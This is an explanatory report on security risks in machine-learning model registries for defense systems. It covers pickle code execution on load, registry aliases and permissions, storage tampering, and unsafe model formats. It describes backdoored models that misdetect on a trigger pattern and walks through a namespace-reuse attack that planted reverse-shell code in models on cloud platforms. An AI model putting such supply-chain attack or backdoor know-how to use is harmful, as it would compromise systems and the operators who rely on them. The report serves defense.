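# Model registries and stored model files in defense machine learning: code execution, signing and tampering

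## How a trained model reaches a defense system

A model registry is a service that stores trained machine-learning models as files, with their names, versions, test records and approval status, and supplies those files to the computers that run them. Software companies use registries to keep track of models that change often. Armed forces are building similar stores for models that forecast equipment failures or identify objects in drone footage. Models pass through the registry between the people who make and test them and the machines that use them, so its security depends on whether a stored file is safe to open and whether it contains the model that officials approved. Little about military registries is public, so most of the evidence comes from commercial and open-source registries and from guidance issued by the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since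 September 2025.

### What a model is, and why it becomes a file

Programmers write the rules for conventional software. In machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers instead let a model learn a procedure from many examples, with corrective feedback when its outputs are wrong. This training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights.

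The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a contractor trains a model to find vehicles in drone video. The model receives each video frame as a grid of numbers that give the color of every pixel. It multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and outputs rectangles, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. With different weights, the same arithmetic would produce different detections or none.

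Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, or pick out the good vehicle detector by comparing two weight files. The Department of Defense warns its testers that weights generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem's inputs and outputs. Models also have many weights. Ultralytics, which publishes a popular family of object detectors, lists 2.4 million for the smallest version of its YOLO26 model and 24.8 million for a large one. Other vision models have hundreds of millions, and language models have billions.

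During training, a model's weights sit in the computer's working memory and are lost when the program ends. To keep or move them, software must write them to disk as bytes, a step called serialization. Another program, the loader, later reads the bytes and makes the model ready to run. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, the standard save function does this with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, and the standard load function uses pickle to rebuild the model in memory. A pickle file contains instructions that the loader carries out.

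To run a trained model, the receiving computer needs the weights, a description of the arithmetic that uses them, settings such as the image size, and sometimes code. The file or set of files that holds all this is the model artifact. Intel's *AI Model — YOLO11s*, the documentation for a sample drone-video application, describes a typical case. The model arrives as a single PyTorch file, which a converter turns into two files, one defining the model's structure and the other holding its weights. Artifacts can be small enough to e-mail. Qualcomm's *YOLO26-Detection* gives 9.2 megabytes for the version with 2.4 million weights, or about four bytes per weight.

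The file also matters because repeating the training may not reproduce it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to allow for the chance that several training runs on the same data will yield different models. A contractor who lost the file could train a replacement that scored about as well, but it would be a different model, and the existing test results would be for the old one.

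### From training to approval

Engineers usually train, test, field and monitor a model, then train it again. Running this pipeline repeatedly is called machine learning operations, or MLOps. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on defenses for machine-learning models, describes a pipeline with four stages: data processing, training, testing and deployment. *Pipeline as a Product* (Bono and Patel, 2023) describes an Army pipeline that also includes monitoring and retraining after deployment. That pipeline is part of Project Linchpin, an Army effort to run one government-owned pipeline for many programs, beginning with intelligence sensors. Patel, who led the project, told DefenseScoop (2023) that machine learning "is almost never done". The project's name may change, but a senior officer said in October 2025 that he did not see the Army giving up the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing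 revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*).

In the example, the contractor's engineers train the model. They check its progress on labeled video held back from training, adjust the model, and save a version whenever it seems worth keeping. The first six versions are disappointing, but the seventh looks good, so the engineers register it by uploading the artifact to the registry, which records it as version 7 of the vehicle detector.

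Registering a model makes it available to people who did not make it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends a secure catalog or repository where people on other missions can find a model, use it, or adapt it to new tasks. Reuse saves work, but it could also spread one bad artifact to several systems. The guide is advice on good practice, so it does not show that every program has such a catalog.

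The program office, the government team that buys the system and manages the contract, then takes charge of the model. Its program manager must make sure that testers can access the trained model and the training data. The Department of Defense tells its test organizations to work with the program manager to write this access into the contract, including access to the trained weights. If the contract omits it, the government may own an aircraft whose model it cannot fully examine.

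Government testing is split between developmental testers, who check whether a system works as designed, and operational testers, who check whether it works for the troops who will use it. The National Academies noted in 2023 that in the Air Force, the program office writes the master plan that sets the thresholds, and developmental testing centers on flight safety. Testers usually move a model in stages toward the real machine. They might run version 7 first in a purely digital simulation, then with some real hardware attached, then in a prototype, and last in equipment close to the production standard. Each stage takes more time and manual effort than the one before. If a late stage reveals a fault in the model itself, some or all of the pipeline has to run again.

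The operational testers also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It must not share any items with the development data, and it must include conditions unlike those in training. For the vehicle detector, these might include snow or a type of truck that the contractor never filmed. Keeping the test data secret guards against a model that does well only because its developers knew what it would be tested on.

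Version 7 passes, and its results go to an authorizing official, who decides whether a system's cyber risk is acceptable and, if so, grants an authorization to operate. The official authorizes the system that hosts the model, and the model's own security assessment is part of the file. If serious weaknesses remain, the official can refuse authorization or accept them with a written justification and a plan to fix them. The Army is trying to speed up this step for software in general. Its Project Gatekeeper, meant to accredit vendors' products faster, went live on October 23, 2026, and the Army plans to add frontier AI models to the security testing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*.

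### From approval to the aircraft

A drone's computer usually has less memory and power than the one that trained the model, and it often has a specialized chip that accepts only certain formats. The contractor, or the company that builds the aircraft's computer, therefore converts the model file. Conversion may change the layout of the arithmetic and may also store each weight less precisely. In Qualcomm's example, storing each weight in eight bits shrinks the file from 9.2 to 3.2 megabytes.

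Converting a model can cause faults even without an attacker. Intel tells users of its drone application to stay on one exact release of the Ultralytics software, because later releases changed a single operation in the last part of the detector. Models exported with the newer software still run on an ordinary processor but fail to compile for the graphics and AI chips. That failure is obvious, but a loss of precision that made the detector miss a few more trucks at dusk would be much harder to notice, so the Department of Defense wants operational testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion.

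Conversion also makes the order of the steps important. If testers examine version 7 before conversion, their results describe a different file from the one the aircraft carries. The converted file has different bytes and may behave slightly differently. A program can convert the model before testing it, or repeat some tests on the converted file. Either way, someone has to record which original each converted file came from.

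Defense differs most from commercial practice in how it delivers models. A company can deploy a new model to its servers in minutes and roll it back just as fast. A military model may move from an unclassified network to a classified one, or to a vehicle with no network, and it often travels on removable media or through a controlled transfer point. Systems closer to the field also have less computing power. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, one speaker says that storage and computing place almost no limits on AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

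The Army's current approach is a "model armory", announced in the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026). Soldiers are to state what they need and receive models that work in denied environments, where an enemy disrupts communications. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge* that soldiers should not have to worry about the technical setup. This complicates security, because the soldier who receives the model is not expected to inspect it, and the equipment may be unable to check with a central registry that the file is still the right one. Any checks the equipment makes must therefore work offline.

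At the aircraft, the operating unit's maintainers install the file, and the loader reads it when the system starts. Intel's application finds the file using a path (a folder and file name) written into its settings. To switch to a custom model, the user copies two files into a folder, changes the path and checks that the confidence threshold still suits the new model. This is a sample for developers, and a fielded weapon system ought to be stricter, but it shows how little has to change for a loader to accept a new model.

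### Monitoring, retraining and the cost of testing again

Once version 7 is in use on the aircraft, conditions begin to differ from its training data. Seasons change, the enemy paints its trucks, or a new camera arrives. Engineers call this drift. The Department of Defense requires its test organizations to enable timely detection of drift and to support a way to return to an earlier version if the current one has problems. The registry therefore has to keep version 6 in working order. An old version on an aircraft doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because there will sometimes be good reason to run one.

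Eventually the contractor retrains the model, and version 8 goes through the same process. The Department of Defense acknowledges that this adds cost. Depending on the change, the data, the revised model and the performance of the whole system may need to be validated again. The program also has to keep and fund test teams and equipment that an ordinary program could wind down after fielding. Aircraft can serve for decades, so a program may be paying for this, and keeping old file formats and converters usable, long after the original engineers have left.

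Meanwhile, the services want faster updates. In a Navy effort called Project AMMO, the time needed to update models fell from six months to a few days, according to Verdict, which cited the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The Marine Corps hopes to go faster still. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025), Lt. Col. Eric Duchene envisioned operators having a faulty algorithm fixed and reloading it while the aircraft was flying. A full round of government testing cannot fit into a flight, so either most updates will get a lighter check or testing will have to become largely automatic. In both cases, more versions will pass through the registry with fewer people reviewing each one.

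### Two dangers

A model file can contain code that harms the computer that loads it. Someone who tampers with a pickle file can add instructions, and the loader may run them before the model processes any video. The computer at risk is the one that opens the file, which may not be the aircraft's. In Intel's arrangement, the drone software reads only the converted pair of files, so malicious code in a PyTorch file would run on the machine that converts it. In a defense program, that machine or a tester's workstation might be on a classified network.

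A file can also load normally and contain the wrong model. The computer is unharmed and the rectangles still appear on the screen, but the weights are not those of version 7. A technician may have copied version 6, a conversion may have introduced a subtle error, or an adversary may have tampered with the file. Bono and Patel warned of enemies who implant trojans to neutralize a model after the Army has deployed it. Such a model could carry a backdoor and find vehicles as well as version 7 does until a chosen pattern appears on a roof.

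A defense against one of these dangers can be useless against the other. A scanner that looks for malicious code will find nothing in a backdoored model whose file holds only numbers. An integrity check can prove that a file is the version 7 that the contractor uploaded, but it won't detect hostile code added on the contractor's computer before the upload. The Department of Defense recommends both code review and integrity checks on models, and a program that does only one of them remains open to attack.

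## What a model registry stores and how it finds a model

Code review and integrity checks help only if they examine the same file that the loader later opens. In a program with a registry, that depends on a chain of lookups. An engineer or software requests a model by name, the registry turns the name into a storage address, and the loader opens whatever is at that address. Anyone who controls one of those steps can change which model the aircraft receives.

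### How a registry differs from other stores

A model registry keeps a catalog describing its files, unlike an ordinary file store such as a shared drive or a cloud storage service. If a shared drive holds a file named "detector_final_2", nobody can tell from the drive whether that model passed its tests or whether a better one has replaced it.

A code repository keeps the history of a program's source files, so programmers can see who changed which line and why. That history is much less useful for a model's weights, because almost all of them change each time engineers retrain the model. A container registry stores containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A team can put a model inside a container, but the registry then tracks the whole package, and the team has to keep the model's test results somewhere else.

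A public model hub resembles a company's model registry, except that anyone can publish on it, while staff choose the models in a company's registry. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, each model is a repository managed with the version-control program Git, as Saraf and Balassiano explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). The repository can contain weights, settings, code and documentation.

The categories overlap, and people use the words loosely. Saraf and Balassiano also count the model catalogs of Google and Microsoft as registries, although many of the models in them come from Hugging Face. A single defense program could use all of these stores. The vehicle detector might start from a public model on a hub, be trained with code from a repository, and be stored in a registry that keeps its files in ordinary cloud storage.

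### The catalog and the files

MLflow, a widely used open-source program that includes a model registry, keeps its catalog of short entries, such as names and test scores, in a database. It keeps large files, including models, in separate storage, which MLflow's *Artifact Stores* calls the artifact store. A small team can run both on one computer. According to MLflow, a growing team can move the catalog to a database server and the files to a cloud service such as Amazon S3. In a large organization, the database and the file storage may therefore have different administrators, and neither may know exactly what the other can change.

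Each registered model has a unique name in the catalog, such as "vehicle-detector". The first model registered under that name becomes version 1, the next becomes version 2, and so on. The catalog links each version to the training run that produced it and can store written notes. It also holds tags, which are short labels with a name and a value. In MLflow's example, a tag named "validation_status" has the value "pending" during checks and "approved" once the version is cleared for use.

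MLflow presents tags, such as "approved" or "pending", as a way to label and sort models. Its description of the registry includes no rule that would stop a loader from fetching a version marked "pending". To enforce such a rule, a defense program has to build it into the software that requests models.

Aliases matter more for security, because software uses them to choose a model. An alias is a movable label that points to one version at a time. If the drone software always requests the vehicle detector with the alias "production", engineers can move the alias from version 7 to version 8 without changing the software. They can return to version 6 the same way if both newer versions perform poorly. One short command can therefore change the model for every system that requests "production" the next time it fetches a copy.

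### From "production" to a file

Suppose a computer preparing software for the next group of aircraft requests the production vehicle detector from the registry. The registry server looks up the alias in the database, finds that it points to version 7, and then looks up the address of that version's files. Databricks, which sells a hosted version of MLflow, documents this second lookup in *Get Model Version Download Uri*. The request contains the model's name and version number, and the reply contains the files' address.

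The computer now downloads the files, either through the registry server or directly from storage. Engineers convert the model for the aircraft's chip, and someone carries the result to the aircraft. The loader on board opens the file at the path in its settings. The aircraft never contacts the registry, so this path is the last pointer used to find the model.

| Lookup | What someone could change | Who can usually change it | Record of the change |
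|---|---|---|---|
| Alias to version | The version that "production" points to | Anyone with edit rights on the model | A notice that gives the time but no user name, if an administrator has set one up |
| Version to address | The address in the catalog entry | Whoever administers the database | The database's logs, if the administrator keeps them |
| Address to file | The bytes at that address | Anyone with write access to the storage | The storage service's logs, if its owner has turned them on |
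| File to running model | The copy on the aircraft, or the path in its settings | The unit's maintainers | The unit's maintenance records |

The first row follows MLflow's documentation. The other rows describe common arrangements, and the details depend on how a program sets up its database, storage and aircraft. Software can also ask for version 7 by number, which skips the first lookup and removes the risk of getting a different version because someone has moved the alias.

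### Who can move the alias

MLflow has four main levels of access: read, use, edit and manage. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists the level each action requires. Adding a new version and moving an alias both require edit access, so in a simple installation, a contractor's engineer who can upload version 8 can also make it the production model before any government tester has seen it. Deleting an alias requires manage access, which is higher. This is odd because a deleted alias would probably just cause an error, while a moved one could put an untested model into service.

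Whoever creates a registered model automatically gets manage rights over it and can grant access to others. If the contractor creates the entry for the vehicle detector, the contractor starts with those rights. A program office that wants to control approvals would do better to create the entry itself and give the contractor limited rights.

According to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, newer releases let an administrator bundle permissions into roles and, from release 3.17, grant rights over versions separately from rights over the model that contains them. This should make it easier to let contractors upload versions while officials keep control of the alias, though a program would have to test how its own release handles each command.

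The finer control has limits. A right over versions covers every version of every model that the user can see, so an administrator can't use it to lock a single version. Release 3.17 also added a "deny" permission that overrides a person's other permissions, but it doesn't apply to the managers of a workspace, the section of the registry that a team shares. The platform administrators above them have unrestricted access, so however a program divides the other rights, it still has to trust a few people who can change anything.

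These rules apply only after someone turns them on. MLflow requires no login until an administrator starts the server with authentication enabled. It then creates an administrator account with a default password, which is published in the documentation along with a recommendation to change it as soon as possible. By default, ordinary users can read every model. A company might accept that, but an adversary who copied the weights of a military detector could study them for ways to fool it.

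These are the defaults of a general-purpose tool, and a military installation of it would have to meet the department's security requirements. Commercial services also offer tighter controls. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of a rule that lets data scientists read production models but not change them.

### What the registry records

If someone moves the "production" alias from version 7 to version 8, an investigator will want to know who did it and when. MLflow's *Webhooks* describes one possible source of this information, an automatic message that the registry sends to another system after a chosen event. An administrator can request a message whenever someone creates a version, sets a tag, or creates or deletes an alias. The feature is experimental and optional, and an administrator can switch it off.

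Each message contains the type of event, the time, and details such as the model's name and version. The documented fields do not include the user who made the change, so an investigator could learn from the message when the alias moved but would need another source, such as the server's access logs, to find out who moved it. MLflow can attach a code computed with a secret it shares with the receiving system, which lets that system confirm that the message came from the registry.

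GitLab's code-hosting software includes a model registry. According to GitLab's *Audit model registry changes*, its audit log now records when models and versions are created or deleted. The log would therefore show that a new version had been added, but not necessarily that the file behind an existing version had changed.

MLflow's list of events has the same gap. It covers changes to the catalog, and overwriting a file directly in storage doesn't change the catalog. Only the storage service could record the overwrite, so a program that monitors just its registry could have a complete history of its aliases and still miss a replaced model.

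### Why "version 7" does not guarantee the same bytes

A version number identifies a catalog entry, which contains the model file's address. If the file at that address changes, the version number stays the same. The reply that Databricks documents for looking up a version's address contains only the address, with no digest that the loader could compare with the file it receives.

Replacing the file requires write access to the storage, and more people may have that access than you would expect from the registry's permissions. In one of the two arrangements MLflow supports, each user's computer has storage credentials and reads or writes the files directly. A training computer whose credentials cover the whole storage area could then overwrite version 7, for example if a script accidentally saves a new model into an old folder.

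In the other arrangement, only the registry server holds the credentials, and users go through it. This keeps the credentials off dozens of laptops. But according to MLflow, everyone with access to the server can then reach the files it serves through that shared identity. The storage service's logs would also show the server as the source of each request, so investigators would have to match them with the server's own logs to identify the user.

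Large uploads can bypass the server even in this arrangement. The server issues temporary addresses, and the user's computer sends the parts of the file directly to storage. MLflow can also issue temporary download addresses, which work for five minutes by default. Anyone who has the address can use it during that time. Because the data does not pass through the server, a scanner would have to examine the file before the upload or after it reaches storage.

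The same model can also have different version numbers in different registries. MLflow numbers the first model registered under a name as version 1. If a classified network has its own registry, the vehicle detector that testers know as version 7 could become version 1 there, and later imports would get numbers even further from the originals. A test report with only "version 7" in it would then be ambiguous, even without tampering.

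Programs can reduce these risks without replacing their registry. Many storage services can block changes to a saved file for a fixed period, and a program can limit write access to one upload process. To prove that a file is the one the testers examined, the program also needs a digest recorded at the time of the test and stored where people who can alter the file cannot alter the digest.

Someone else can even gain control of the storage address. Amazon S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and each bucket's name is unique across all customers. If an organization deletes a bucket but leaves its name in the registry's settings, another customer could create a new bucket with the same name. MLflow warns that it would then send model files to an attacker without detecting the change. Administrators can prevent this with an optional setting that names the account expected to own the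 bucket, which makes Amazon refuse requests if a different account owns it.

### When someone else takes over a model's name

Names on public hubs have a similar weakness. Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an outsider could exploit it through what they call model namespace reuse. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its publisher and its title, as in the researchers' invented example, DentalAI/toothfAIry. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the name DentalAI and upload a different model under the old title. Software that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry will then receive the new model.

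If the publisher deletes its account, requests for the model fail until someone else takes the name, so users have a chance to notice. But if the publisher first transfers its models to another account, as might happen when one company buys another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, even after the old account is deleted. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model, with no failed requests to alert them.

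Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside those that Google has verified as deployable. The researchers found several models with the check mark whose publishers no longer existed. They registered one publisher's name and uploaded a model under the old title, with code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the container hosting the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

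The researchers repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and the code ran there too. It had the same permissions as the Azure service running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's part of the cloud. They removed the code from the models after both demonstrations.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered models with names that someone could take over. A search of open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub found thousands that referred to such names, including some popular projects. The researchers reported the exposed names on Kaggle and in the GitHub projects but did not demonstrate an attack there. They described no case of a criminal or a government using the method, so their work shows that the attack was possible but provides little evidence of how often it happens.

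Google received the report in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. It marks these models as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no fix by either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. Either company may have changed its rules since then.

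Users can protect themselves by requesting one exact revision of a model. On Hugging Face, they can specify a Git commit, a saved state of the repository whose identifier Git computes from its contents. If a new owner of the name uploaded a different model, it would not match the old identifier. MLflow's version numbers don't provide this protection because the registry assigns them in sequence. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organizations scan and verify a model, copy it to storage they control, and load it only from there. They advise searching code for old model names, including in default settings and comments, where programmers tend to forget them.

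These findings come from public platforms and apply only partly to military registries. A registry on a closed network is exposed when a contractor brings in a public model as a starting point, rather than each time a drone starts. If the contractor's training script downloads that model by name, running the script again later could download a different model. Keeping an internal copy prevents later changes, but the copy retains any problems the model already had.

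Names can also cause access problems inside a private registry. MLflow ties many access rights to a model's name, so a careless renaming could leave a ban on the old name or give someone rights over the wrong model. The server now blocks renaming a model while any role refers specifically to the old or new name. An administrator has to remove those permissions first and restore them afterward.

### What is known about military registries

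The Army's Project Linchpin would presumably need a registry to store and supply the models from its shared pipeline. An outsider cannot tell from the public accounts which registry software Linchpin uses, who can put a model into production, or how many fielded systems get their models from it. Bono and Patel's description dates from 2023, when much of the pipeline was still a plan, and the later revamp makes their description less reliable as a guide to the present.

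Even less public information is available about the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Department of Defense. The department advises keeping a shared model catalog, but this does not show that the office runs one.

The Army's model armory is part of Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which grew out of a September 2025 exercise with technology executives. One of the project's first aims was to create ways to deliver AI models to tactical units, according to Song (2026), in *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*. In March 2026 the U.S. Army said that Team Black was developing the armory to serve every level from data centers to units in the field.

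In May, the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) still listed the armory as one of the project's three lines of effort. It also mentions pilots within 30 to 90 days, but those are for cyber-defense tools. None of the three statements reports that a unit has received a model from the armory or explains how the armory stores models, controls access or checks files. They show that the Army was building the armory in the first half of 2026, but not whether any of it is in use.

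According to the March announcement, the system "delivers custom AI capabilities" in answer to a soldier's request. How it does this could make a large difference to security. If it chooses from a stock of finished models, testers can examine every model before any soldier asks for it. If it adapts a model to each request, it will produce new files that no test team has seen, and the Army will need a way to approve them quickly.

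A model would be harder to recall from a unit that has lost communications, because the unit will keep using its local copy. If officials withdraw version 7 because they have found a backdoor, the unit may not find out until it reconnects. The Army has not said publicly how the armory would handle such a recall.

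## Why loading a model file can run code

A computer must load a model file before anyone can use the model. In some formats, loading only copies numbers into memory, but in others the loader runs instructions in the file, so whoever wrote the file decides part of what the computer does.

### Data and instructions

A data file supplies values to a program whose steps are already written. For example, a settings file for the vehicle detector in JSON, a common text format, might give an image size of 640 and a confidence threshold of 0.25. The loader reads these values and puts them where its programmers intended. A wrong value could ruin the detections, but it could not add a step to the loader's code.

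Because a pickle file contains instructions, it can save many more kinds of object than a JSON file can. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, JSON normally handles only some of Python's built-in types, while pickle handles an enormous range, including types that programmers have defined. But loading a stranger's pickle can also let the stranger run code, which loading a JSON file does not in itself do.

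A data file can cause code to run if the program loading it treats its contents as instructions. For example, a JSON file might contain the name of a function, which the loader looks up and calls. Some model formats work this way.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Python's source code describes a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine", a small interpreter inside the loader. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. It has no loops, conditional branches or arithmetic. It works mainly on a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to or take from. It also has a memo, a set of numbered slots that store objects for reuse.

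The security company behind Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) traced the machine as it loaded a harmless list. The list contains the number 1, the text "2", and a dictionary (a table of paired entries) that pairs 3 with 4. Without the memo and some housekeeping, the steps are these:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterward |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | Creates an empty list | List |
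| MARK | Adds a marker | List, marker |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | List, marker, 1 |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "2" | List, marker, 1, "2" |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | List, marker, 1, "2", dictionary |
| BININT1, twice | Adds 3 and then 4 | List, marker, 1, "2", dictionary, 3, 4 |
| SETITEM | Stores the pair in the dictionary | List, marker, 1, "2", dictionary |
| APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | Finished list |
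| STOP | Returns the list and ends | Empty |

These steps only build a list. But pickle has no dedicated instructions for many of the objects in a model, such as PyTorch's arrays of weights, so the loader has to call other Python code to rebuild them. An instruction called GLOBAL names a Python module (a file of code) and a function or class inside it. The loader imports the module if necessary and puts the function or class on the stack. Another instruction, REDUCE, calls it with arguments from the stack and puts the result there. A third, BUILD, can finish the object by calling one of the object's own functions with saved data.

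Pickle saves a function's name but not its code, so the file loads only where the right module is already installed. This hardly limits an attacker, because Python comes with functions that delete files, start other programs or run text as code, and by default the loader imports any function named in the file. Strictly, the file stores names and arguments, but an argument can be the text of a whole program. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes pickle more loosely as storing code "inline with its data". According to Trail of Bits, an import can be enough by itself, because Python runs a module's code when importing it.

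### Why the loader cannot tell a helpful call from a hostile one

Python's documentation gives a harmless example of why loading sometimes has to run code. An object called TextReader opens a text file and returns one numbered line at a time. A program can save the file's name and the current line number, but it cannot save the open file, because that connection to the disk ends when the program does. When another program loads the TextReader, the TextReader's code has to reopen the file and read forward to the saved line before it can return more lines.

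A pickle can make the loader open a file on the user's computer by giving its name. If someone changed the saved name, the loader would open a different file in the same way. The format records which function to call and with what arguments, but has no place to record why. A fixed list of bad functions would not solve this problem, because a function that deletes a temporary file can also delete a test report.

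Python used to check whether certain functions were marked as safe to call during loading. Its developers removed these checks in version 2.3, in 2003, and dropped "any pretense" that loading an untrusted pickle might be safe. They wrote that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety, and that no use of pickle justified the effort.

Python's documentation now warns that pickle "is not secure" and that users should load only data they trust. They should not load files from untrusted sources or files "that could have been tampered with". The second condition matters more for a registry, because testers may fully trust the contractor that supplied a model without knowing who else could write to the folder where it has been stored for a year.

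A program has to finish any integrity check before it starts to load a file, because the loader can start carrying out instructions before the rest of the file has arrived. Displaying a pickle's contents with Python's command for that purpose is also risky, because the command loads the file. For suspect files, Python's documentation recommends a separate tool that lists the instructions without carrying them out.

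### Other ways a model can bring code with it

Other formats can also contain code or specify code to run, so replacing pickle does not remove the problem. They differ in when the code runs and whether the user has to allow it.

| Source of the code | When it runs | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | During loading | Nothing, unless the loader has a restricted mode |
| Custom layer in a Keras file | During loading | The user turns off safe mode, or the loader fails to apply it |
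| TensorFlow graph | Mainly when the model runs | Nothing |
| Extension operator | When the model runs | Someone installs the operator's code |
| Python scripts beside the weights | During loading | The user usually sets a trust option |

Keras is a library for building models out of layers. Its current format is a ZIP archive that describes the layers in JSON, but the archive can also contain code. A programmer can write a custom step, called a Lambda layer, which Keras saves as compiled Python code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, explain that a setting called safe mode, on by default, blocks this code. If the user turns safe mode off, the code can run during loading.

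Safe mode has not always worked. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models. Each flaw let a crafted file run code during loading. Both tools had replaced pickle with JSON, but their loaders used names in the JSON to find Python functions, so a file's contents could still determine which code ran. In one case, Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user loaded a file in Keras's older format. Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode "as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway, in release 3.11.3.

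A model in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can be a graph, which is a stored plan of operations. TensorFlow's developers warn that its models are programs and that using an untrusted one is "equivalent to running untrusted code". Some of the library's standard operations can use files or the network, and Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that abused such features while a model was making predictions. The user gets no prompt, because running the graph is the normal way to use the model. The developers advise running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access.

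A graph can also use an operation that TensorFlow doesn't include. Engineers add these extension operators to support a special sensor, for example, or to speed up a slow step. An earlier version of TensorFlow's policy warns that anyone who supplies an operator's code can run whatever they like. The code usually comes separately from the graph, so someone has to install it and may treat it as a routine dependency. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300*, an entry in a catalog of model threats, describes a warning for graphs that contain unknown operators, whose code runs when the model makes a prediction. A tester who only loaded such a model would not have run that code.

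The last and most open route is Python scripts that developers publish beside the weights, because a new kind of model may need arithmetic that no standard library contains. On Hugging Face, the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option to let the loader import these scripts. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub, has a similar option.

Even a library with a safe format may recommend pickle for some uses. XGBoost, which engineers often use for forecasts from tables of data, can save a model as JSON, which contains no code. According to Digregorio and colleagues, its documentation recommends pickle for users who also want to keep all the training settings. A program that forecasts equipment failures could therefore have safe files for everyday use and pickle files for retraining.

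### How common custom loading code is

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted models with loading scripts on five public platforms by looking for a "custom code" tag or for the file names that loaders normally import.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Models with custom code | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
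| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The great majority of models on the large platforms do not need such scripts, so a program that refused them would lose few options overall. The loss could be greater for a vehicle detector, because OpenMMLab specializes in object detection and other vision tasks. However, OpenMMLab has its own loading library, and the researchers counted every repository there without applying the test they used elsewhere, so its 100% figure is not directly comparable with the others.

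The researchers then traced function calls from the files a loader imports first to find which scripts it would reach. This cut the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They ran three programs that look for weaknesses in code and a fourth, YARA, that looks for known signs of malware.

The results are less alarming than the totals suggest. One program, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there concerned a minor issue with how programmers check for errors. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialization, which means that some of the scripts stored beside the weights also load pickles.

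YARA found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. More than four-fifths of those matches were for the signature of a 3D-graphics file format, and most of the other common ones were for code that appears to check whether it is running in a virtual machine. The paper's conclusion calls such checks malicious code, but its results section says that they do not confirm malicious behavior. The study is good evidence that thousands of public models run their publishers' code during loading, but it provides little evidence of how many publishers mean harm.

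Users who turn on the trust option, which lets a model's custom code run, may not understand what they are allowing. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found users who believed that the option only let the loader read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision. None of the five platforms studied fully sandboxed custom code during loading. The researchers warn that private registries may differ. A military registry could ban custom code.

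### How flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial threat database listed as vulnerable in January 2026.

Of the flagged models, 3,757, or 22%, appeared in 5,040 software projects. The most frequent name belonged to a small model that Hugging Face uses for testing, so a mention does not always mean real use. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public web applications and in projects that had published 185 software packages, mostly containers. Developers had retrained 136 of the models into 419 new ones. YOLO11 had 100 direct descendants, the most of any flagged model. It belongs to the Ultralytics family, which a drone program might choose for finding vehicles.

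A flag is a scanner's judgment that a file could run code or behave in a hidden way. It doesn't show that anyone has planted anything. Nguyen and colleagues read the projects' code but did not run it to see which projects loaded the files. They examined 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model and judged that 553 lacked the applicable protection. In 272 of these, the loading function had no such protection. In another 261, the function had it, but the programmer had left it out or turned it off.

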